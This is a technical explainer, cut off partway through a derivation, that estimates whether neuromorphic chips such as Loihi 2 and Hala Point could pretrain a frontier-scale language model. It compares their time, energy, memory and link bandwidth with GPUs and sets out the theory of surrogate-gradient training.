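# Could neuromorphic hardware train frontier-scale AI models, or only run them?

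## Neuromorphic chips, and how training differs from inference

Neuromorphic chips are computer hardware modeled on the brain. They keep memory beside the circuits that compute, whereas a conventional computer moves data between a separate memory and processor for every calculation. Their units mostly stay idle until a signal arrives, much as nerve cells do. Engineers pursue this design mainly for energy efficiency, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Large AI models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which do dense arithmetic on many numbers at once.

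For *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, Scallan (2026) interviewed Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester. Rhodes says that when a neuron receives no pulses, the hardware can put its processor to sleep. The brain stores what it knows in the connections between neurons, not in a separate memory that it has to load from. Copying that arrangement saves energy, but Rhodes adds that it restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

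The potential energy saving is large. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy used by one 64-bit access to off-chip memory at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

### The spiking neuron

Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units hold an internal voltage and send a pulse (a spike) when it crosses a threshold. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, write as

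$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E_L) + R_m I(t), \qquad V \ge V_{\text{th}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{spike, then } V \leftarrow V_{\text{reset}}$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $E_L$ its resting level and $I(t)$ the input current. The resistance $R_m$ sets how far a given current pushes the voltage, and the time constant $\tau_m$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. Under a steady current, the voltage drifts towards $E_L + R_m I$. The neuron fires only if that level is above the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$. It then resets, charges up and fires again, more often when the current is stronger.

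Neurons use less energy when they aren't spiking, but the threshold for spiking makes training harder. The standard training method needs derivatives, and because a neuron's output jumps when it spikes, its derivative is zero or undefined. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth approximation called a surrogate gradient.

### The main kinds of chip

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is the best-known digital spiking design. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes a chip with up to 128 cores, each holding a group of neurons and all the synapses (weighted connections) leading into them. The cores communicate only by spike messages. A spike can carry a whole number of up to 32 bits, though eight bits is typical. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports 8-bit weights. The Loihi design has no off-chip memory,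 so a bigger network needs more chips.

Loihi 2 also supports on-chip learning, in which the chip itself computes the changes to its weights. It uses local learning rules, which rely only on signals available at or near each weight. Intel's rules combine recent activity in the sending neuron, recent activity in the receiving neuron, and a third signal, such as a reward or an error, that can differ from neuron to neuron. Intel says these rules can support approximations of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

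Hala Point holds 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second (20 petaops) and more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. The efficiency figure comes from an artificial test network of 14,784 layers, fed with random noise. The engineers had removed nine in ten of its connections, and about a tenth of its neurons were active. Intel's announcement also gives a rate of 380 trillion synapses processed per second. Even if each counts as two operations, that is less than one petaop, so the 20 petaops probably include operations that a dense network would need but this sparse one skipped. Hala Point would perform far below these figures on a model without such sparsity.

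Intel first installed Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. In Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard says there is no plan to replace conventional processing entirely. He expects neuromorphic systems to take over secondary tasks inside a supercomputer.

SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the company SpiNNcloud, is a many-core machine whose chips each hold 152 small ARM processors. Each processor runs a short program when an event arrives and sleeps in between. Both the neurons and the learning rule are software, which makes this the most flexible of the spiking machines. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof of concept in which the chip carried out an entire training cycle, sending spikes backward through a small network to deliver error signals. Unlike Loihi 2 chips,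 each one has 2 GB of ordinary memory attached. The makers have produced more than 35,000 chips for a machine of about five million processors.

BrainScaleS-2 is a mixed-signal chip, meaning that it is part analogue and part digital. Its neurons are physical circuits in which a capacitor charges and leaks according to the equation above, and only the spikes travel as digital messages. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports that the chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapse circuits. An analogue sensor at each synapse measures how closely the spikes of the two neurons it joins follow one another. A small processor on the chip can use these measurements to adjust the weights, and *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes computing such updates as the processor's primary purpose. BrainScaleS-2 is therefore designed to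 learn, but it is tiny. Its weights are also coarse. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) reports that each weight in the prototype has six bits, which allows 64 possible values.

Engineers usually build larger spiking systems by connecting chips on circuit boards, but traffic between chips on a board is much slower and uses much more energy than traffic within one chip. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that addresses this by mounting 64 small chips on a single silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The system has 150 million neurons and consumes about 100 watts. The team demonstrated it by simulating zebrafish and mouse brains, a very different task from training a language model.

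The remaining two machines are relatives of the spiking chips. Both keep memory and computation together, but neither depends on spikes.

In-memory computing goes furthest in merging memory and computation, because the multiplication takes place inside the memory array that stores the weights. IBM's HERMES Project Chip has 64 such arrays of 256 by 256 cells, and *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) puts its capacity at 4,194,304 weights. Each cell stores one weight in four devices made of phase-change material, whose electrical conductance can be set and then persists. An input number sets the length of a voltage pulse, the pulse drives a current through each cell in proportion to the cell's conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire. The designers built the chip for inference, which means running a finished model, and *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory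 compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) reports 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

NorthPole, also from IBM, is fully digital and runs ordinary neural networks, with 224 MB of memory spread among and beside its 256 cores. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) call it an inference chip and prepare its models offline on other hardware. In this train-then-deploy pipeline, GPUs train the model, and engineers then convert the finished weights and transfer them to the neuromorphic chip.

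The table compares the machines. Its memory totals come from multiplying the published figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Machine | Size | Precision | On-chip memory | Support for learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (digital spiking) | Up to 128 cores, 1 million neurons, 120 million synapses | 8-bit weights; spikes of up to 32 bits | 192 KB per core, about 25 MB in all | Programmable three-factor local rules | Intel; *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* |
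| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | 140,544 cores, 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | As Loihi 2 | About 27 GB | As Loihi 2 | Intel |
| SpiNNaker 2 (many-core) | 152 processors per chip | 8- and 16-bit integer matrix units | 128 KB per processor, about 19 MB in all, plus 2 GB off the chip | Any rule that fits in software, backpropagation included | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| BrainScaleS-2 (mixed-signal) | 512 neurons, 131,072 synapses | Analogue neurons; 6-bit weights on the prototype | About 98 KB of weights, at 6 bits each | On-chip processor for weight updates | *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*; *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* |
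| DarwinWafer (wafer-scale) | 64 chips, 150 million neurons, 6.4 billion synapses | — | — | — | Zhu and colleagues |
| HERMES (analogue in-memory) | 64 arrays, 4.2 million weights | Analogue weights; 8-bit inputs and outputs | The arrays themselves | Built for inference | *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* |
| NorthPole (digital, no spikes) | 256 cores | 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers; 16-bit floating point | 224 MB | Built for inference; training happens offline | DeBole and colleagues |

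Hala Point's synapse count is not equivalent to a parameter count, the usual measure of a language model's size. Its 27 GB of memory provides less than two bits for each of its 128 billion synapses, so the full count is only possible with very coarse weights or with connections that the chip compresses or generates by formula. Intel's brief allots up to 128 KB of each core to synapses, enough for about 18 billion uncompressed 8-bit weights across the whole machine. By comparison, Patel and Singh put the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 140 GB with 16 bits per weight. NorthPole has far more memory per chip, but DeBole and colleagues still needed 84 cards to hold an 8-billion-parameter model and its working data.

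### What training involves

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats a cycle of three steps, usually on a batch, meaning a group of inputs processed together:

1. In the forward pass, text goes in at the first layer, each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights and hands on the result, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A formula, the loss, then measures how far those probabilities were from the token that actually came next.
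2. In the backward pass, backpropagation works from the last layer to the first and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. That quantity is the weight's gradient.
3. In the weight update, an optimiser moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Inference consists of the forward pass alone. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

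The two extra steps require more memory and precision as well as more arithmetic. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the hardware has to store them or compute them again. Common optimisers such as Adam also store two extra numbers for every weight. Weight updates are often tiny, and an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. Rounding to the nearest value erases any update smaller than half the gap between two values, unless a more precise copy of the weight is stored somewhere. A chip with ample memory and precision for running a model can therefore have too little of both to train it.

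There is a widely used rule of thumb for the arithmetic. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token, and inference about 2. The 2 comes from the forward pass, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The backward pass has two jobs of about that size, namely finding the gradient of each weight and finding the error signal to hand to the layer before, so it adds 4. The weight update happens once per batch and hardly registers. For a model with $N$ parameters and a training set of $D$ tokens,

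$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Patel and Singh apply the training formula to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, and get $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Running that model takes about 140 billion operations per token. The rule leaves out the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. This computation becomes substantial for long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, $N$ should count only the weights in use.

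By the rule, training a model on a token takes only three times as much work as running it on one. For neuromorphic hardware, the more important difference is how often the chip uses each weight it fetches. When a model generates text for one user, the hardware fetches every weight, uses it for a single token and must fetch it again for the next. Patel and Singh show that this leaves a GPU's arithmetic units waiting on memory. Keeping the weights next to the arithmetic units removes that delay. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so a GPU can use each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens, which makes the fetch time per token small. Neuromorphic designs therefore reduce a delay that slows inference much more than training. This doesn't rule out training on them, but a large advantage at inference does not automatically carry over.

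### The stages of a training run, and how large runs have become

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining produces a general model by training it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples to adapt it to a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers or sequences of actions, known as rollouts, and a grader or an automatic check scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists both pretraining and reinforcement learning as part of the work behind the model, which was released in 2026.

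The latest published estimate for the largest training run is nearly $10^{27}$ operations, for GPT-6 Astra. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports the figure, which the New York Times took from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That is more than 50 million times the compute used to train GPT-1 in 2018. Before GPT-6 Astra appeared, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

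Not every leading model takes that much computation to train. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its Claude models used no more than $10^{26}$ operations, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment that the statement concerns most of the models released in 2026, so the very largest may have used more. $10^{26}$ is therefore a reasonable round figure for frontier scale, and if anything a low one. By the rule of 6, it corresponds to a model with a trillion active parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

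### Three meanings of "could train"

The claim that neuromorphic hardware "could train" AI models can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Pretraining a frontier model from scratch is the most demanding task. The chips would have to perform $10^{26}$ operations or more in a reasonable time, store the weights, intermediate results and optimiser state, and produce a model as good as one trained on GPUs. None of the machines in the table has come close to this.

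Updating a finished model is a far smaller job than pretraining one. Updates include fine-tuning and adjusting a few weights on a device in the field, for instance to recognise a new hand gesture, one of Intel's examples for Loihi 2. Intel says it hopes Hala Point will lead to language models that learn continuously from new data, so that developers don't have to retrain them periodically. That would also be a form of updating, because the models would have to be pretrained first.

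Neuromorphic chips might also do part of a training run while GPUs do the rest. The obvious candidate is generating rollouts, because that is inference. A chip that cannot compute gradients could still generate rollouts and send them to GPUs for the weight updates.

Compute thresholds, limits on chip sales and other controls on model development depend in practice on frontier pretraining needing large numbers of conventional accelerators. They would weaken if neuromorphic chips could do that pretraining. If the chips can only run models trained on GPUs, the controls remain mostly effective, and the chips mainly affect who can run a finished model, where and for what, and how widely trained models spread among people whom no developer or state supervises.

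## Calculations: what a frontier training run would ask of neuromorphic hardware

This section estimates how far today's neuromorphic machines are from pretraining a frontier model. The example run uses $10^{26}$ operations to train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. It runs on a set of machines like Hala Point, Intel's system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The calculations use manufacturers' published peak rates, which real training runs don't sustain, so the results are best cases.

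Time and energy grow in proportion to the number of operations. A run of nearly $10^{27}$ operations, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would take about ten times as much of both as a run of $10^{26}$. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal projection on LessWrong, gives $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations for a 2028 model, which would take 200 times as much.

### Time and the number of chips

At Hala Point's stated peak of 20 petaops, one machine would need

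$$\frac{10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{16} \text{ per second}} = 5 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 158 \text{ years}$$

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 640 machines, or 740,000 chips. Intel gives the area of a Loihi 2 chip as 31 square millimetres, so 740,000 of them would cover only about 23 square metres, the area of about 325 standard wafers. At full power the machines would draw 1.7 megawatts, which is little for a data centre.

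The same training run would take far fewer GPUs than neuromorphic chips. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops for dense 8-bit training arithmetic, so one GPU nearly matches the stated peak of a Hala Point system. At peak, about 735 Rubin GPUs would finish the run in 90 days, and the 40,000 in NVIDIA's reference design for a 100-megawatt site would finish it in 40 hours.

Even this comparison favours Hala Point, because its 20 petaops probably include operations that its sparse test network skipped. If so, the chips carried out only about 0.2 petaops, since about 1% of the full network's connections needed computing at a given step. The synapse rate in Intel's announcement allows at most 0.76 petaops, at two operations per synapse.

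The training run's $10^{26}$ operations include no such discount. Hala Point could perform at most 0.76 petaops on a dense model. At that rate, one machine would need about 4,200 years to finish the run, and finishing in 90 days would take about 17,000 machines, with nearly 20 million chips in total.

The lower count of 640 machines therefore assumes a very unusual language model. Throughout training, it would have to work with nine-tenths of its connections missing and nine-tenths of its neurons inactive, and it would have to end up as good as a dense model trained with $10^{26}$ operations.

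### Energy

The run would use 1.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at 15 trillion operations per joule, the efficiency Intel measured on its test network. Intel's other figures describe a machine that performs 20 petaops at its maximum power of 2,600 watts. That is 7.7 trillion operations per joule, which would nearly double the energy to 3.6 GWh.

For a GPU at the same precision, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists 4.5 quadrillion dense 8-bit integer operations per second at 1,000 watts. At that rate, the GPUs alone would use 6.2 GWh for the run. NVIDIA says a complete server with eight of these GPUs draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, which raises the total to 11 GWh. The newer Rubin GPUs would use less energy, even counting the whole 100-megawatt site.

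| Hardware | Basis of the figure | Trillion operations per joule | Energy for $10^{26}$ operations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | Measured on the sparse test network | 15 | 1.9 GWh | Intel |
| Hala Point | Stated peak at maximum power | 7.7 | 3.6 GWh | Intel |
| Hala Point | Dense work at the stated synapse rate, maximum power | 0.29 | 95 GWh | Intel |
| B200 GPU | GPU alone, dense | 4.5 | 6.2 GWh | Lenovo Press |
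| B200 server | Eight GPUs with the rest of the server, dense | 2.5 | 11 GWh | Lenovo Press; NVIDIA |
| Rubin site | 40,000 GPUs with everything else on the site, dense | 7 | 4.0 GWh | NVIDIA |

In the most favourable case, Hala Point uses about a third of the energy of a B200 and half that of a Rubin site. On dense work, it uses more than 20 times as much energy as the Rubin site. NVIDIA also lists a 4-bit training format that doubles the Rubin rate, which would reduce the site's energy use to 2 GWh. Intel measured Hala Point in 2024, so a newer neuromorphic machine would probably improve on it.

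Actual runs use much more energy than any of the ideal figures for GPUs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, informally estimates that 300 megawatts of older chips running for three months at 40% of their peak rate complete $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which is about 50 GWh per $10^{26}$ operations. This figure can't be fairly compared with Hala Point's 1.9 GWh, because nobody knows what fraction of its peak a neuromorphic machine would reach in a long training run.

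Intel itself expects the large savings to come from doing less pretraining: its announcement suggests that models which learn continuously could save gigawatt-hours.

### Memory

Training needs far more memory than inference. In the usual mixed-precision set-up with the Adam optimiser, each weight takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy that the chip uses in its multiplications
- 2 bytes for the gradient
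- 4 bytes for a precise 32-bit copy that receives the updates
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

A trillion weights therefore need 16 terabytes (TB) during training. Running the finished model at 4 bits per weight takes only 0.5 TB, a thirty-second as much.

A Loihi 2 chip with all 128 cores has about 25 MB of memory. Chips in use often have slightly fewer working cores. Hala Point averages 122 per chip, and *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports 120. The table uses 128 cores for single chips and the actual count for Hala Point.

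| Hardware | Memory per unit | Units to train (16 TB) | Units to run at 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 chip | 25 MB | 640,000 | 20,000 |
| Hala Point | 27.6 GB | 580 | 18 |
| B200 GPU | 180 GB | 89 | 3 |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 56 | 2 |

These counts are minimums. Synapses can use only 128 KB of the 192 KB in each core, so the Loihi counts would rise by half if all 16 bytes had to sit in synaptic memory. The counts also assume that the network fills every chip completely, which real networks don't do. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) describes how another team mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. That is about 4 million synapses per chip, against Intel's stated maximum of 120 million. A language model's regular layers should pack better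 than a fly's brain, though probably not perfectly.

A mixture-of-experts model would need even more storage. If the trillion weights are only those used for each token, the full model has several times as many, and the hardware has to store all of them with their optimiser state.

Activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass, also take up memory. A standard model with 128 layers that pass along vectors of 25,600 numbers has about a trillion weights. Storing only the input to each layer, at two bytes per number, takes 6.6 MB per token. The chips would then have to recompute everything inside each layer, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

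A 90-day run processes 2.1 million tokens per second. The machines must therefore hold 14 TB of activations for each second of average delay between a layer's forward and backward work on a token. The 640 machines needed for the arithmetic have about 17.7 TB of memory in total. After weights and optimiser state are stored, the remaining memory would cover a delay of about an eighth of a second.

Inference also needs memory for working data, since a model keeps a cache of the text so far for each user. Patel and Singh put this cache at 43 GB for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when the text is 128,000 tokens long. But inference doesn't have to store data for a backward pass, and an operator short of memory can serve fewer users or shorter texts.

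Backpropagation and Adam require storing activations and optimiser state on any hardware. Training on Loihi 2 would take hundreds of thousands of chips because each chip has little memory and no way to attach more.

### Why training gains less than inference

Neuromorphic chips save energy chiefly by keeping weights next to the arithmetic and by skipping inactive neurons. Both savings shrink in training.

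**Large batches already spread the energy of fetching weights over many tokens.** By Patel and Singh's figures, fetching one 8-bit weight from off-chip memory takes 160 to 325 picojoules, many times more than the arithmetic for a single token. If the chip uses the weight for 4,000 tokens, the fetch uses less than a tenth of a picojoule per token, so keeping the weight in on-chip memory would save almost no energy.

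The same holds for speed. Dividing a chip's peak rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to run at that peak. For a Rubin GPU this is about 910. Each 8-bit weight is used in two operations per token, so the GPU must process about 460 tokens per fetch to reach its peak. With one token per fetch, it would run at about 0.2% of its peak. A training batch for a large model usually contains millions of tokens, far more than required.

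Better neuromorphic chips would not change this, because all the training text is available in advance. Intel says Hala Point's advantage is that it reaches its efficiency without collecting inputs into batches, which would delay the processing of live data such as video. Pretraining uses no live data, so this delay does not arise.

Batching also helps GPUs at inference when many users share a model, but less than in training, because each user has a separate cache. Patel and Singh note that memory bandwidth limits how fast these caches can be read at any batch size.

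**Error signals are less sparse than spikes.** A neuron that doesn't fire sends nothing forward, so the chip can skip it. In the backward pass, the same neuron may still receive an error signal, because a slightly higher voltage might have made it fire. That signal is a graded number, so the hardware must multiply, whereas a spike requires only an addition. *Sparse Spiking Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that the usual surrogate-gradient training works on dense arrays and so gains nothing from sparse spikes.

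*SATA* (2022), which presents an accelerator for training spiking networks, compares the energy needed to train spiking and conventional networks. The spiking network took 1.27 times as much energy, even when the hardware exploited sparsity in both. The main reason was the backward stage, which took 2.74 times as much energy as its conventional counterpart because the spiking network repeats its multiplications at each time step. Exploiting sparsity reduced the ratio of spiking to conventional energy from 3.28 to 1.19 for computation, but only from 1.28 to 1.27 for moving data. The result applies to one design and one training method, and newer methods may do better, but it shows that a network can use little energy to run and still need more than a conventional one to train.

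**Small updates need more than 8 bits.** Suppose an 8-bit weight can take values between −1 and 1, with a gap of about 0.008 between neighbours. Rounding to the nearest value erases an update of 0.00001, even though 400 such updates in the same direction would add up to half the gap. To avoid this, the hardware can keep a more precise copy of the weight, or round up or down at random, with odds that depend on the distance to each neighbouring value. Random rounding preserves small updates on average but adds noise.

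Low-precision multiplication is not in itself an obstacle. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, 8-bit floating point is probably now the usual format for frontier pretraining, and NVIDIA's specification includes formats as small as 4 bits. GPUs can use these formats because they have room to store a more precise copy of each weight. Gradient descent needs that copy when its steps are small, and Loihi 2 is short of space for it.

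**Chips have to exchange more data than their links can carry.** If a trillion weights are spread evenly over 740,000 chips, each chip holds a block of about 1,160 by 1,160. For each token, the block receives about 1,160 numbers and sends about 1,160 in the forward pass, then does the same in the other direction in the backward pass. At 2.1 million tokens per second, about 10 billion numbers flow through each chip every second. Hala Point's links between chips carry 5 TB per second in total, or 4.3 GB per second per chip. Even at one byte per number, that is less than half the required rate, and messages that pass through several chips would add to the load. Sparse activity would cut the forward traffic considerably, but the backward traffic by less. A Rubin GPU does nearly as much arithmetic in one package as a whole Hala Point, so much less of this traffic has to leave the chip.

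Intel has already met this problem on a smaller scale. According to its technical brief, congestion between chips limited some applications on Pohoiki Springs, an earlier system of 768 chips. Loihi 2 has faster links and can broadcast a spike within the receiving chip, so the spike crosses the link only once. But its built-in network connects at most 16,384 chips, so a training run on 740,000 chips would have to join 46 such networks by some other means. The 20,000 chips needed to hold the finished model at 4 bits are only slightly more than one network can connect.

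Developers normally reduce the traffic within a model by keeping several copies of it. Each copy processes part of the batch, and the copies then average their gradients before updating the weights. For a trillion weights at 16 bits, each copy contributes 2 TB of gradients per batch. Any hardware using this method must do the averaging, but only once per batch, so fast links can handle it. However, every additional copy needs memory for its own weights and activations, and memory is Loihi 2's scarcest resource.

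### Leaving the backward pass to GPUs

One way around several of these problems is to let neuromorphic chips run the forward pass and GPUs do the rest. *Sparse Spiking Gradient Descent* mentions that researchers already use this arrangement, known as chip-in-the-loop training, for spiking networks. At frontier scale it could save little, because the GPUs would still have to do two-thirds of the arithmetic, however efficient the neuromorphic chips were.

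The GPUs would also need the activations. Sending only each layer's input would require moving 14 TB per second, and the GPUs would then have to recompute the other activations inside every layer, which repeats the forward pass and eliminates the saving. Sending all the activations avoids the recomputation but multiplies the traffic. Neuromorphic hardware is better suited to generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, because a rollout is finished text and takes up very little space.

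### What a machine built for training would look like

These calculations show how far current machines fall short of what a frontier training run needs, but not that neuromorphic training is impossible. Intel designed Loihi 2 for research on small, fast, low-power tasks. A designer with a different goal could provide more memory, more bits per number and faster links. Some recent designs already include hardware for the backward pass, although for much smaller networks.

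*SpikON* (2026) describes an accelerator for spiking networks that learn as data arrives. One engine performs the matrix multiplications for both the forward and backward passes. The chip calculates a gradient at each time step, sums the gradients and then updates the weights. Its computing units share a global memory through a controller, much as in a conventional accelerator.

*A Multiplication-Free Spike-Time Learning Algorithm and its Efficient FPGA Implementation* (2026) is closer to the neuromorphic idea. It implements training on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Weights have 12 bits and error terms 10, and most of the arithmetic consists of additions and bit shifts. The design encodes error signals in the timing of spikes and sends a 5-bit time stamp only when a neuron is active. Inactive neurons produce no error signal. The backward pass can therefore be event-driven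 too, at least in a small network, but this does not show whether error signals this coarse could train a large language model.

A scaled-up version of such a chip could easily store the 16 TB in ordinary memory chips beside the processor, as the few dozen GPUs in the table do. But the processor would then have to fetch its weights from outside and, like a GPU, process inputs in large batches to use each fetched weight for many inputs. This would make it a conventional accelerator that is good at skipping zeros. Large batches are also awkward for spiking neurons, because each neuron needs a separate voltage for every input in the batch.

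The alternative is to keep everything on the chips, which preserves the neuromorphic layout. During training, gradients and optimiser state sit beside their weights, so an update moves no data over long distances. The saving is modest, since updates happen once per batch. But the machine needs the memory of hundreds of thousands of chips, and links fast enough to make them work as one.

In either case, neuromorphic hardware's main remaining advantage over GPUs would be its ability to exploit irregular sparsity. The B200 doubles its 8-bit rate to 9 quadrillion operations per second when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, but Patel and Singh note that general-purpose hardware handles irregular patterns poorly. A chip that skips any zero could in principle reduce computation by far more than a factor of two. For that to matter in pretraining, the network has to stay sparse in both the forward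 and backward passes while learning about as well as a dense one.

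## Theory: surrogate gradients and local learning rules

A sparse spiking network can compete with a dense one only if there is a good way to train it. Researchers have developed many learning rules, but those that suit neuromorphic chips best tend to give the poorest estimates of the gradient.

### Surrogate gradients

A spiking neuron's output is a step function of its voltage $V$, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$. Raising a silent neuron's voltage very slightly leaves it silent, so neither its output nor the loss changes.

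Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along each path from a weight to the loss. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) show in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that the slope of the step is a factor in these products. A single zero factor makes the whole product zero, so a weight that affects the loss only through spikes gets a zero gradient and never changes.

Surrogate gradients solve this by altering only the backward pass. The neurons still send real spikes forward, but the gradient calculation replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a smooth curve. With a sigmoid curve, the replacement is

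$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(V - V_{\text{th}})}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dV} = a\,s(1-s)$$

where $a$ sets how steep the curve is. Take $a = 4$ and a neuron 0.25 below threshold. Then $s$ is 0.27 and the surrogate derivative is $4 \times 0.27 \times 0.73 \approx 0.79$. For a neuron 2.0 below threshold, $s$ is only about 0.0003 and the surrogate derivative about 0.001. The true derivative is 0 in both cases. The surrogate therefore passes most of the error to neurons that nearly fired or only just fired, and almost none to neurons far from the threshold.

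A steeper curve resembles the real step more closely but gives fewer neurons a sizeable gradient. With $a = 25$, the neuron 0.25 below threshold gets a surrogate derivative of 0.05, while a neuron exactly at threshold gets 6.25. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) note that training becomes unstable and performs poorly as the surrogate approaches the true step. The curve's exact shape matters much less than its steepness, and researchers have successfully used piecewise linear, exponential and arctangent-based versions.

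Even a well-chosen surrogate fails if most neurons stay far below threshold. *NeuronSpark* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from the development of a spiking language model, in which neurons that almost never fired stopped receiving any useful gradient.

Gygax and Zenke also asked what a surrogate gradient approximates. They found that for a single neuron that fires at random, with a probability given by the sigmoid, the surrogate derivative is exactly the derivative of the neuron's average output. In networks with several layers, using the surrogate is equivalent to smoothing each neuron's output in this way while holding the spikes from the previous layer fixed. This gives the method some theoretical support, but mainly for networks with random firing, and most spiking networks are deterministic.

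The theoretical support for surrogate gradients also has limits. A real gradient adds up to zero around any closed loop of weight settings, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended. Gygax and Zenke added up a surrogate gradient around such a loop and did not get zero. Surrogate gradients are therefore not, in general, the gradient of any loss function, not even a smoothed version of the real one.

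Surrogate gradients can even have the wrong sign. In one of the paper's examples, a weight raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. The neurons are steep sigmoids, so a true derivative exists for comparison. Apart from a positive factor that both routes share, the true contributions are about 0.0035 upward and 0.0007 downward. A flatter surrogate gives 0.011 upward and 0.017 downward, which reverses the direction of the update. Surrogate gradients still train spiking networks well in practice, and researchers use them as the standard of comparison for local rules.

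### Backpropagation through time

Even a spiking network without loops has a memory, because each neuron's voltage carries over from one time step to the next. With the threshold set to 1, Neftci and colleagues write this as

$$V[t+1] = \alpha V[t] + I[t] - s[t]$$

Here $I[t]$ is the input current, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after the leak, and $s[t]$ resets the neuron after a spike. An input at step 10 can help cause a spike at step 50, so the gradient must account for effects across time steps as well as layers.

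Backpropagation through time computes gradients by unrolling the network into one copy per time step. The copies share the same weights and each feeds into the next, so together they form a very deep feedforward network. The forward pass goes through the copies in time order, and the backward pass then goes through them in reverse. The gradient of a weight is the sum of its gradients in all the copies.

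The backward pass needs the neurons' states in reverse order, so the hardware must keep all of them until the forward pass ends. For $N$ neurons and $T$ time steps, that is on the order of $NT$ numbers. A Loihi 2 chip simulating its maximum of a million neurons would produce 2 GB of 16-bit voltages in 1,000 steps, about 80 times its total memory.

GPUs handle this much better because they have plenty of attached memory and can process a large batch at each time step as one dense multiplication. Standard machine-learning software also calculates the gradients automatically once the programmer supplies a surrogate. Memory can still run out, though. Neftci and colleagues mention that GPU memory limited the size of spiking networks for recognising gestures.

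Long sequences are a weakness even on GPUs, because each time step has to wait for the one before. Simeone (2026), in *Modern Neuromorphic AI*, traces this to the reset. Without the reset, the voltage is just a weighted sum of past inputs,

$$V[T] = \sum_{t<T} \alpha^{T-1-t}\, I[t]$$

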